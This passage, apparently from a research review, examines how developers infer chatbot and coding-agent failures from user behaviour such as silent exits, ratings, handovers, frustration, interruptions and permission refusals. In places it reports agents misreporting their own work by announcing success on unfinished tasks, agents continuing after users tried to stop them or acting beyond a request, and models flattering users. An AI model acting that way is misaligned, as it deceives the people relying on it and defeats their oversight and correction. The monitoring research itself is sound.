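Hwang and colleagues combine such signals. Their model classifies an abandoned query as successful when the user spent meaningful time on the page, did not scroll down at once or scan deeply, and did not reword the query in a way that suggests a struggle. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.68 on abandoned queries, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.45 for the rule it replaced. The judges who labelled the queries inferred success from recordings and did not ask the searchers.

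Slow service can also drive people away. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied this using congestion at model providers, which delays some replies for reasons unrelated to their content. On compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, each doubling of the first wait lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. The delay had no detectable effect on which answer visitors voted for, although such a vote cannot show the effect of a delay that slows both answers. In a set of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, slower replies also made users less likely to continue. A developer with overloaded servers could therefore see more people leave even though the answers were as good as before, and needs to log response times to identify the cause.

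Copying looks like a better sign that someone found a use for the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), the experimental platform logged each copy, whether by button or by highlighting, along with pastes into the input field and new chats. But an ordinary chat service cannot track where copied text goes. Copy logs also miss customers who take a screenshot or remember a short answer such as "30 days".

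*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) checked reading behaviour against users' own judgements. The study recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. When workers compared two answers side by side, a program given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time. One that used mouse and gaze data was right 64% of the time, or 63% without the webcam data. People tended to read further into answers they liked. This is evidence that silent behaviour reflects opinion, but it concerns a choice between two answers. Workers also had to ask at least three questions per topic, so the study can't show what it means when someone leaves after one.

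A repeated request can expose a failure that the first conversation did not. One student in *MonitrLLM* complained that ChatGPT "talked in circles" about a coding problem, worked on it alone for a while and then came back with more questions. But the kettle customer might return a week later because she has forgotten the limit. If she first asked on her phone and then, without logging in, on a laptop, the shop's records would show two different customers. To link the two visits, the shop would have to keep an identifiable history of what each person asked.

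Closer reading of a transcript does not make up for missing observations. Potts and Sudhof asked two language models to identify "walkaways", conversations that end unresolved without a complaint, from transcripts alone. The models agreed in only 49% of cases, with a kappa of 0.16, which is close to chance agreement.

### The missing reactions in one-turn conversations

In Potts and Sudhof's sample of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, 63% had only one user message, so they contain no user reaction to the model's reply. Counting these conversations as successes would mean guessing at missing data.

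Some methods include a label for interactions that can't be judged. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which infers satisfaction from programmers' next prompts, uses "Cannot Judge" when there isn't enough evidence. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted interactions into good, bad and unknown based on the user's follow-up message, according to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*. Such a label helps only if the unknowns stay in the total. If a dashboard reports "good" as a share of good plus bad, the figure represents all users only if silent users fared as well as those who wrote again.

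Let q be the share of conversations with one user message, f₁ the failure rate among them, and f₂ the failure rate among longer ones. Then

overall failure rate = q·f₁ + (1 − q)·f₂.

The log gives q exactly, and users' reactions give some idea of f₂ but none of f₁. With q at 63% and f₂ at, say, 30%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 11%, if every silent user was well served, to 74%, if none was.

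*MonitrLLM* provides a rare measurement of f₁ because its students reported the outcomes themselves. They reported failures in 9 of 75 one-turn conversations (12%) and 36 of 119 longer ones (30%), or 23% overall. A monitor that found all 36 failures in the longer conversations but counted silence as success would have put the overall rate at 19%. If it had instead assumed that silent exits failed as often as longer conversations, its estimate would have been 30%. Most silent exits in this group had gone well, as far as the students could tell. But another service can't assume its own f₁ is 12%, because there were only 25 students, they chose which conversations to submit, and they could not report mistakes they had not noticed.

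Longer conversations have the same gap at the end, because the user never answers the last reply. Saito and colleagues tested their detectors on the messages that followed dissatisfying replies, so the test excluded any reply so bad that the user left. Detectors trained on such data cannot learn how users who left reacted to the last reply.

A developer can estimate f₁ by asking a random sample of departing users whether they got what they needed, much as *Leaving So Soon?* did with searchers. The question will annoy some users, and those who answer may differ from those who ignore it. Asking is still better than assuming in advance what it means when a user leaves without comment.

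### Lost customers as a late trace

Some users stop coming back after bad experiences. *SkillChain* (2026), a study of shopping assistants that work from images, measures this with a return rate, the share of users who come back within a set period. One version uses a period of seven days, so a user who gets a wrong answer on Monday can't be counted as lost until the following Monday. By then, everyone who asked the same question that week may have received the same wrong answer. A seven-day return rate would also be almost useless for a kettle shop, whose customers may buy something only once a year.

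A fall in return visits can nevertheless be strong evidence, particularly in a randomised experiment. If the shop gives half its customers a new model and fewer of them come back, a quiet season can't explain the difference, because it would affect both halves. Hwang and colleagues trusted visits per user enough to test their own measure of success against it. In 12 experiments that had significantly changed visits per user, their measure moved the same way in seven, the opposite way in one, and not clearly in four. But visits per user rarely changes enough to detect. Across about 4,000 experiments, their measure changed significantly roughly two and a half times as often as visits per user did. A fault that ruins a small share of answers could easily leave the return rate unchanged.

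Whether a user coming back is a good sign also depends on the product. A search company wants its users back the next day, but a customer who comes back to a refund assistant about the same kettle probably still has a problem. The shop would learn more from whether she buys from it again, though that takes even longer to find out.

Continued use doesn't prove that the model serves someone well either. Users may come back because it flatters them, and in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long on average after messages expressing romantic interest. Others keep using the model but only for easier tasks. One frustrated student in *MonitrLLM* "resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". That student still counts as retained in a return rate, but the log no longer captures the harder requests where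 the model failed.

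## Escalating: complaints, ratings, handovers and interruptions

Users who leave without a word give the developer little to work with, but some users escalate, meaning that they make an effort to appeal to someone other than the model or to stop it. The kettle customer escalates if she presses thumbs-down, sends the shop a report, posts a screenshot on social media or asks for a human. A user of an agent that edits files or places orders can also interrupt it, undo its work or refuse it permission to act. Escalations are rare, and although people seldom make this effort for no reason, escalations vary greatly in how reliably they indicate failure.

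### Ratings, reports and public complaints

*Reading Between the Lines* followed 372 Google programmers who used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. They could rate every answer but rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. More people respond when a service asks them directly. Taobao, an Alibaba shopping site, invites customers to score each support chat from 1 to 5. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report that 17% of chats received a score, though human workers handled most of those chats.

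People who rate answers aren't a random sample of users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Claude's replies, warns that users may be more likely to rate replies that were notably good or notably bad. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 customers are unhappy with their answer, and that 5% of unhappy customers leave a rating but only 1% of happy ones do. The shop receives five thumbs-down and nine thumbs-up, so 36% of its ratings are negative although only 10% of its customers were unhappy. *Who's in Charge?* still treats changes over time within the ratings as informative. This is reasonable as long as the same sorts of people keep rating for the same reasons, but a more prominent rating button could change the figures without any change in the model.

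A thumbs-down alone also gives little information about what went wrong. *Feedback by Design* describes such feedback as noisy, sparse and mostly limited to yes or no. A thumbs-up can even reward a fault, as happened when users' ratings favoured a flattering model.

A written report takes more effort and can include the conversation, so the developer can check the complaint against the answer. Some services ask for reports when a user seems upset. In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* cites a developer who read the code and said that the program asks Anthropic's employees to share their transcript when they seem frustrated. Such prompts bring in more reports, but employees know the product far better than most customers.

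A public complaint is harder to use because a screenshot may omit the messages that explain the answer, and the developer often can't find the conversation in its logs. One popular post can prompt others to complain about the same thing, so 500 posts don't necessarily mean 500 independent failures. But a wave of complaints can be right, as in two periods when the quality of Claude's answers fell.

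### Asking for a human

*Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* used a request for a human as one sign of a very bad conversation, both alone and combined with negative sentiment. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024) recorded 165 escalations over five months in the 1,413 sessions where customers used a company's support bots, a rate of 11.7%. In another 1,883 sessions, customers never used the bot, in some cases because they had opened the wrong page or refreshed it during a slow login. Including those sessions would have lowered the escalation rate to 5.0%.

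Requests for a human are an imperfect sign of failure. Some customers ask for a person before the bot has answered, while others put up with a bad bot because they don't expect a person to be available. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, considered hang-ups and requests for an operator too noisy to use as labels for frustration, so they had people read the conversations instead.

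A low handover rate can mean that the chatbot solves customers' problems, or that customers give up before they reach anyone. According to *Customer Service Operations* (2026), developers program a chatbot to make a limited number of attempts before it transfers the customer, so the rate depends partly on that limit. Suppose the refund assistant fails 300 of 1,000 customers. If it transfers them after one failed attempt, the handover rate is 30%. If it makes four attempts first and 200 of the 300 leave in the meantime, the rate drops to 10%, even though the assistant has solved no more problems.

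Even customers who stay with the bot to the end may get poor service, which the automation rate alone does not reveal. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent with an automation rate of 84% to 88% in the weeks after its release. In a comparison with a control, experts found at least one error in how the agent addressed the customer's needs in 9.3% of its conversations, compared with 25.9% for the control. In a separate check, the rate of critical errors was 0.7%.

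Repeat contact can also be used to label failures. Alibaba counts a chat as unresolved if the customer contacts Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. Wang and colleagues used this measure, alongside ratings, in a randomised experiment in August 2024. An AI agent handled standardised requests while a human worker supervised each chat and could take it over. An algorithm also watched the chats and handed some to the supervisor because the request was beyond the agent or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. The study matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar chat that a human had handled from the start.

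| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Repeat contact, compared with human-only chats | Rating, compared with human-only chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed over a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Algorithm handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 6.0 percentage points higher | 0.93 points lower |
| Supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | 3.2 percentage points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 points lower |
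| No handover | 35.0% | No clear difference | 0.86 points lower |

A handover from this agent could therefore go well or badly. When the request was simply beyond the agent, customers were served as well as those who had dealt with a human throughout, although their chats took 19% longer. Chats without a handover would look like successes on a dashboard, and customers did not come back unusually often after them, but those who rated them gave much lower scores. Wang and colleagues think these customers disliked the way the agent communicated. Only about 16% of the chats in that comparison had a rating.

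The result for frustrated customers needs more caution. The researchers could match chats on the type of issue and the customer's history, but not on how easily the customer became annoyed, so some of these customers might have been dissatisfied with a human too. Timing may also have contributed, because the algorithm tended to detect frustration late in the chat, and the workers who then took over wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than workers did after other handovers.

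Repeat contact is also an imperfect label. It followed 43% of all chats in the experiment, and humans handled nearly all of those chats without AI. Customers may return because a promised refund is slow to arrive, and those who have given up on the company do not return.

### Detecting frustration

Alibaba's algorithm escalated on the customer's behalf when it detected frustration. The simplest way to detect frustration is with a word list. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested a list of swear words, insults and words for negative emotions on 555 conversations from an automated service that books appointments and directs callers to the right department. Every conversation the list flagged involved a frustrated caller, but it found only 1% of the conversations that did.

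Most users of this service did not swear. Their messages averaged about three words, and they showed frustration mainly by repeating themselves, which need not involve any negative words. In one example, a user could come only after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system missed this and offered the next free slot.

A language model does much better because it can read the whole conversation. Given a description of frustration and the full text, GPT-4o found 96% of the frustrated conversations, and 74% of its flags were correct. Many of its false alarms came from customers who calmly answered "no" to one proposed time after another. When it saw only the last message, its overall score dropped sharply. A smaller model trained to recognise negative sentiment did worse. Using the last message, it found 58% of the frustrated conversations, and 51% of its flags were correct. It did not recognise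 repeated requests as frustration, and when it read whole conversations, it classified the system's apologies as negative.

These figures depend on the sample. Users were frustrated in about a third of the conversations, because the researchers had chosen the two parts of the service most likely to annoy people. If GPT-4o had the same sensitivity and specificity (83%) in a service where users were frustrated in 5% of conversations, its positive predictive value would drop from 74% to 23%. The labels are also uncertain, since the three annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48).

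*Reading Between the Lines* applied a similar method to Google's programmers. A language model found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Together, these make up more than 13 times the share of turns that had a rating. At first the model often marked pasted error messages as negative because they contain many words such as "failed", so the researchers added a step that picks out the programmer's own words and scores only those. The final labels matched human judgement in 75% of the turns they checked, and in 85% of negative ones. The researchers acknowledge that sentiment reflects what the user thinks of an answer, and that a correct answer can frustrate someone who doesn't understand it.

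Anthropic nevertheless uses a word list in Claude Code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the leaked code scans prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", and appears to log that the user was negative. Tangermann reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that the company puts this signal on a dashboard as one measure of whether people are having a good experience. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, told Scientific American that a word list costs almost nothing to run, while a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. He described the word list as a way to see whether frustration rises or falls between releases.

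Low sensitivity is less of a problem for that purpose. If one frustrated user in a hundred swears and that share stays the same, a doubling of frustration still doubles the count. The count becomes misleading if the mix of users changes, such as when a new release attracts people who swear more. Anthropic also can't use it to identify the conversations that frustrated the other 99 users. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Scientific American that a company may later use a signal collected for one purpose in ways that users neither expect nor agree to.

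### Interrupting an agent

Suppose the kettle shop's programmer asks a coding agent to change "14 days" to "30 days" on the returns page, and the agent starts rewriting the whole page. If the programmer stops it, the interruption marks a mistake. But the programmer might also interrupt an agent that has made no mistake, because the shop has just decided on 45 days or because the first few changes were enough.

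Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people supervise a coding agent. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

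Anthropic explains the combination as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. The data fit this explanation but do not rule out others. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that automatic approval may have risen partly because people changed a default they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

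Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, at 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases, they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% they had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed their request. The largest group is hard to interpret because it combines corrections, which suggest a mistake, with context that the user had left out.

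Studies of agents that browse the web find a similar mixture. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) treats interruptions as a normal part of long tasks, in which people add to, revise or withdraw a request. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often realised what they wanted only as they watched, as when a person asks an agent to buy toothpaste and mentions the brand only after seeing it pick the wrong one. Others took over to prevent an irreversible mistake. If they were right about the danger, the log would contain an interruption but no error.

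In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns in the Claude Code sessions, often just as the agent finished a plan and was about to start work. The step that ends planning made up 0.1% of all the agents' tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Stopping an agent at that point is sensible supervision, since nothing has changed yet. In a clearer case of failure, a user asked for an update to a README file (a project's introductory document) and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

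The user's next action is therefore more informative than the interruption itself. Repeating the request suggests that the agent strayed from it, while adding a requirement suggests that the request has changed. A developer also has to account for changes in the mix of users. If 20% of turns come from experienced users who interrupt 9% of the time, and the rest from new users who interrupt 5% of the time, the overall rate is 5.8%. If the experienced users' share grows to 60%, the rate rises to 7.4% even though the agent is no worse.

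Changes within a stable group are easier to interpret. Among Anthropic's employees, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

A low rate of interruptions from beginners is weak evidence that an agent is behaving well, because the users least able to correct an agent are also the most likely to leave. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at sessions that had run into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or an unhappy user. Users whom Claude rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of these sessions without any code to show for them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

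Some interruptions come too late to prevent harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that completed consequential actions before anyone could reasonably react, and others that carried on after the user tried to stop them. An ignored interruption is serious evidence of misbehaviour, whatever the user's reason for interrupting. A developer can check the log for actions that follow a stop command.

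### Undoing work and refusing permission

Programmers discard much of what coding agents write. Baumann and colleagues compared the code that agents produced with the code that users finally saved to their projects, because deletions may not appear in the conversation. They found that 59.4% of the agents' lines survived. Users deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest. Deletion does not always indicate failure, since people also delete working code that they no longer want. The true share of discarded work may be higher, because users who abandon everything the agent wrote never upload the session.

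Open objections give more information about the cause. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including an earlier release of SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or resisted the agent. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success when the task was unfinished. Users caught these reports, which OpenAI's working definition would count as deceptive. Programmers can often test a claim of success by running the code. The study can't show how many false reports went unnoticed, and it leaves out developers who silently rejected or rewrote the code.

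People rarely refuse permission, although refusals should be the most useful trace because they come before the action. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more carefully, though they may reject a plan only because it differs from what they had in mind.

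Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. To test how carefully people check requests, Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers might have been more careful if their own projects had been at risk. A monitor that relied on refusals would still have missed more than five in six of these commands.

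Anthropic published the experiment to support a change that removes most of these requests. Since August 2026, an automatic classifier has reviewed actions in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Logs from those sessions mainly record what the classifier blocked and contain far fewer user decisions.

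## How many failures users react to

Counting complaints shows how often users react, but not how many failures pass without a reaction. Estimating that requires finding the failures first, including the ones no user mentioned. Potts and Sudhof used language models to find failures in WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, most of them with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They kept the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

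### A count of 62,557 failures

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read each conversation and tagged its turns with any of 63 signals. Fifty signals describe the assistant's behaviour, such as making a factual error or an unstated assumption, and 13 describe the user's, such as correcting the assistant or repeating a request. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation, and labelled the conversation as a success or as a visible, invisible or mixed failure.

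The label "visible" applies when a user complains, restates a request, or asks a pointed question about the answer. In a mixed failure, the user reacts to one fault and misses another, for example by correcting a wrong date without noticing that the assistant has dropped a requirement.

Opus found failures in 62,557 conversations. It labelled 7,632 of them visible (12%), 49,368 invisible (79%) and 5,557 mixed (9%). Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for open signs of failure would catch just 12%. A perfect detector of reactions would also flag the mixed conversations, and so catch 21%.

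When a failure is invisible, the user may have missed it, or may have noticed it but did not react. The count therefore tests the first two premises together and can't show which premise fails more often.

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible and mixed failures into seven named categories, and a conversation can belong to several. An eighth category, for failures that fit none of the others, applied to only ten conversations.

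| Category | What happens | Example from the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The conversation ends unresolved and the user does not object | The assistant gives the rule but not how to start a return, and the customer leaves |
| Silent mismatch | A plausible reply serves a different goal from the user's | The assistant explains how to get the kettle repaired |
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | "The window closed after 14 days." "Thanks." |
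| Drift | The conversation loses touch with the original goal | The assistant moves on to advice about limescale |
| Death spiral | The assistant repeats itself despite corrections | It answers "14 days" three times |
| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses itself without saying so | It says 14 days, and later 30 |
| Partial recovery | The assistant fixes part of a failure | It corrects the limit but still gives an old returns address |

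The first three are the most common, and each outnumbers all the visible failures combined. Some of the rarer categories don't quite fit the label "invisible failure". A death spiral, for example, by definition includes a user who keeps objecting. When Opus labelled a failure visible but also gave it one of these categories, Potts and Sudhof counted it as visible to avoid inflating the invisible share.

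They also checked whether each kind of failure occurred more often in each subject area than expected by chance. Among the ten largest areas, visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where users can run the code and can often explain what went wrong. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, and confidence traps with factual subjects. The measure can exaggerate small differences, and the contrasts were weaker in plain percentages. Still, the results suggest that developers will have trouble comparing complaint rates between subjects, because a low rate may mean either that the model makes few mistakes or that users have no easy way to find them.

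### The effect of one-turn conversations

Conversations with only one user message, which make up 63% of the total, raise the invisible share because a failure in them almost always counts as invisible. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the failures in those longer conversations. Across all conversations, 13,189 failures were visible or mixed. If all of these occurred in longer conversations and made up half of the failures there, the longer conversations contained about 26,400 failures, of which 29% were visible and 21% mixed.

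The 50% sensitivity applies to longer conversations, whose users are probably more willing than average to object. For a monitor that has to cover all traffic, 21% is the more relevant figure, because most of that traffic consists of single questions.

Potts and Sudhof also checked whether their results were out of date by having four newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answer 2,000 one-turn requests again. The original replies had failed 41.7% of the time, and the new ones less than 10%. Potts and Sudhof report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

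That last result follows from the design, since no user saw the new replies and so nobody could object to them. The experiment gives evidence about how often newer models fail and in what ways. For example, Sonnet never went off topic, whereas the original replies did so 74 times, but it gave more than the user had asked for in 558 replies, up from 344. The experiment can't show whether users notice more or fewer of the newer models' failures.

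The 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main count. If one-turn conversations failed at that rate, about 98% of the longer ones would have to have failed to produce the overall rate of 63%. But the estimate of 26,400 failures in longer conversations implies that about 57% of one-turn conversations failed. Perhaps the 2,000 requests were unusually easy, or perhaps the labels shifted between runs. Either way, the failure rate is less certain than the exact total of 62,557 suggests.

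### How far to trust the models' verdicts

Potts and Sudhof support their labels by reporting how often Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 10,000 conversations. The two models agreed 94% of the time (kappa 0.84) when both worked from the reports of tags, and 86% of the time (kappa 0.62) when both read the conversations directly.

Those percentages are averages over the four labels, with each label treated as a separate yes-or-no question. If one model chooses "invisible" and the other chooses "success", they still count as agreeing on the other two labels, "visible" and "mixed". The figures for the separate labels imply that the models gave the same verdict on about 88% of conversations when they used the reports, and on a little over 70% when they read the conversations.

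High agreement on the reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two models that read the same summary can reach the same verdict even if the summary is wrong. The models make the difficult judgements earlier, when they tag the conversation, and they agreed much less on those. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the assistant, but 0.49 for whether a reply contained a factual error and 0.20 for whether the assistant had made a silent assumption. The count of invisible failures depends on recognising faults like the last two.

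Mistakes by the models would affect some labels more than others. When a model wrongly marks a good answer as a failure, the user has usually had no reason to object, so the false failure counts as invisible. If half of the 49,368 invisible failures were really successes, the invisible share would drop from 79% to 65%, and the sensitivity of open reactions would rise from 21% to 35%. In the longer conversations, the same correction would lower the invisible share from 50% to 33%. Even with this many errors, most failures in the whole sample would still draw no reaction, but most failures in the longer conversations, where users had a chance to react, would draw one. Failures that the models overlooked would push the figures the other way.

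A different search of WildChat found a much lower failure rate. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) collected examples of chatbot failures to test search systems. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, searched 507,729 English conversations from 2025 and flagged 2.9% for errors, compared with Potts and Sudhof's 63%. These conversations were more recent, and the search looked for faults in the assistant's behaviour, such as breaking a formatting rule several turns after the user set it. Potts and Sudhof also counted conversations that left the user's goal unmet. These differences may explain much of the gap, and the choice of model may explain some of the rest.

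The gap greatly affects how useful a flag is. With the rephrasing signal from the refund example, 91% of flags would be correct if 63% of conversations contained a failure, but only 15% would be correct if 2.9% did.

A model's verdict is most convincing when the conversation contains the proof, as when an assistant contradicts itself or ignores an instruction. It is least convincing for a silent mismatch, where the model has to guess what the user wanted and the user is the better judge.

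### Asking users what went wrong

*MonitrLLM* collects that judgement through a browser extension. In its trial, 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States used ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and reported conversations they considered worth reflecting on, good or bad. They described each one, said what it was for and how it had gone, rated it from 1 to 5, and linked to the transcript. After the researchers dropped reports with dead links, 194 conversations from 25 students remained. Two researchers coded every conversation separately, then resolved their disagreements. They recorded a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one, however bad the transcript looked.

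By this standard, 45 conversations failed. The students sent at least one follow-up prompt in 61.5% of conversations. The approximate counts below, calculated from that share and the failure rates given earlier (30.0% with a follow-up and 12.0% without), show how well a follow-up would signal a failure.

| | Follow-up | No follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| No failure | 83 | 66 | 149 |
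| Total | 119 | 75 | 194 |

The alarm goes off in 36 of the 45 conversations with a failure, a sensitivity of 80%, and stays off in 66 of the 149 without one, a specificity of about 44%. Of the 119 conversations it flags, 36 contain a failure, a positive predictive value of 30%. The alarm catches most of the failures largely because it goes off in most conversations. A reviewer who opened these reports at random would find a failure 23% of the time, so following the alarm improves the odds only slightly. On a service where 5% of conversations fail, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 7%.

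How often people follow up also depends on the task. Students followed up in 80.0% of coding conversations and 69.2% of conversations about plans and advice, but the failure rates were only 32.0% and 11.5%. Even if every failure had led to a follow-up, treating follow-ups as a sign of failure would have been correct at most 40% of the time for coding and 17% for planning. Someone planning a trip may ask another question because the first answer was useful.

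Low ratings would have missed most of the failures. Only about 12 of the 194 conversations received a 1 or a 2, so an alarm based on those scores could have caught at most 27% of the failures, even though the students rated every conversation they reported. One student sent 16 follow-ups, gave the conversation a 4, and noted that about 10% of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate. Students also gave higher ratings when ChatGPT made factual errors (3.57 on average) than when it misread their request (2.80). The researchers think this is because some students had only partly detected the errors.

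### Why 80% and 12% are not comparable

The shares of failures caught by follow-ups (80%) and by open complaints (12%, or 21% with the mixed cases) are not directly comparable, because the two studies count different failures. *MonitrLLM* includes only those that a student recognised. If ChatGPT invented a date and the student believed it, the conversation counted as a success. Potts and Sudhof tried to include such cases, so their total contains many failures that could not have prompted a reaction.

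The signals also differ, because a follow-up can be any further message, including a new question, whereas a failure counts as visible only if the user reacts to it. Potts and Sudhof applied the label only to conversations they had already judged to be failures, so their study doesn't measure how often complaints are false alarms, as when a customer insists on a wrong refund rule.

Applied to Potts and Sudhof's sample, the follow-up alarm would flag every conversation longer than one turn. Its sensitivity is about 42% using the estimate of 26,400 failures in these longer conversations, or about 58% if one-turn conversations failed 41.7% of the time. Both figures are below the students' 80%, as expected when the total includes failures that users did not notice. But WildChat's users were also different people talking to older models, and the students may have left many short, forgettable conversations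 out of their reports.

*MonitrLLM* is more informative about the second premise. About four in five of the failures that students noticed occurred in conversations where the student wrote again. Students reacted to the failure in the chat at most that often, because some of those messages will have been about something else.

### Friction that helps

In a larger study, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined what users do once a conversation runs into difficulty. They analysed 249,834 conversations from the Claude website, sampled between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers, from Stanford University, wrote the questions. Anthropic ran them through Clio, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations.

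Friction here means anything that slows the user's progress towards a goal, including wrong answers, vague requests and rounds of clarification. Clio found friction in 49.7% of conversations. The model caused it in 38.6% of those cases, mostly because there was something it could not do, and the user caused it in 19.4%, usually by making a vague request. Both contributed in the remaining 42.0%, for example when a user left out a detail and Claude guessed wrong. Counting all friction as model failure would therefore be wrong in nearly a fifth of cases and only partly right in another two-fifths.

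Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The definition of friction probably explains much of the contrast with Potts and Sudhof's finding that 79% of failures were invisible. Friction was defined as difficulty or misalignment between the user and Claude, which is easiest to detect when the user reacts. A customer who quietly accepts a false refund rule shows no sign of difficulty.

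Shao and colleagues also had a model judge whether the friction was productive, meaning it led to clarification, deeper understanding or a better result.

| What the user did | Share with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Any direct repair of the misunderstanding | 61.8% |

Direct repair was the most common response, occurring in 49.7% of conversations with friction. Users reworded or repeated their request in 22.3%, which was less successful. Of the conversations where users only changed the wording, 19.8% ended unproductively, compared with 40.4% of those where they tried again without an image they had originally included.

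How these results affect the third premise depends on what the developer wants to detect. A monitor for conversations that end badly would raise many false alarms if it flagged every correction, since most conversations with a corrected factual error went on to make progress. A monitor for model errors should keep those flags, because the assistant still made the mistake and the next user might not know enough to correct it.

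Searching for rude language would detect very little of this friction. Clio classified the user's tone as rude in 0.9% of all conversations. Even if all of those conversations contained friction, they would make up less than 2% of the conversations with friction.

The friction figures are weakly validated. The researchers developed each question on ten WildChat conversations, rewriting it until the model's answers matched their own on all ten. They could not check the answers on Claude conversations, because Clio does not reveal the conversations. Anthropic found that some of the outside researchers' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude data, and says such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns that questions that force the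 model to name a problem exaggerate how often things go wrong. The friction question at least allowed the model to answer "no".

### Who notices

The number of traces should also depend on what users know. The best large-scale evidence comes from Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, which could be separate from programming skill. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce and spotted the case it handled wrongly.

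A session counted as a verified success if the person achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices achieved at least partial success 60% of the time, compared with 80% or 81% for users from intermediate to expert. The comparisons adjust for the type of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

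These results fit the idea that knowledgeable users catch more errors, but they can't prove it. Claude rated users' expertise partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A user who noticed a mistake and said so could earn a higher rating for that reason alone, so a link between expertise and correction is partly built into the measure. Similarly, the definition of trouble includes users expressing dissatisfaction, so if a novice overlooks an error that no test catches, the session may never count as troubled.

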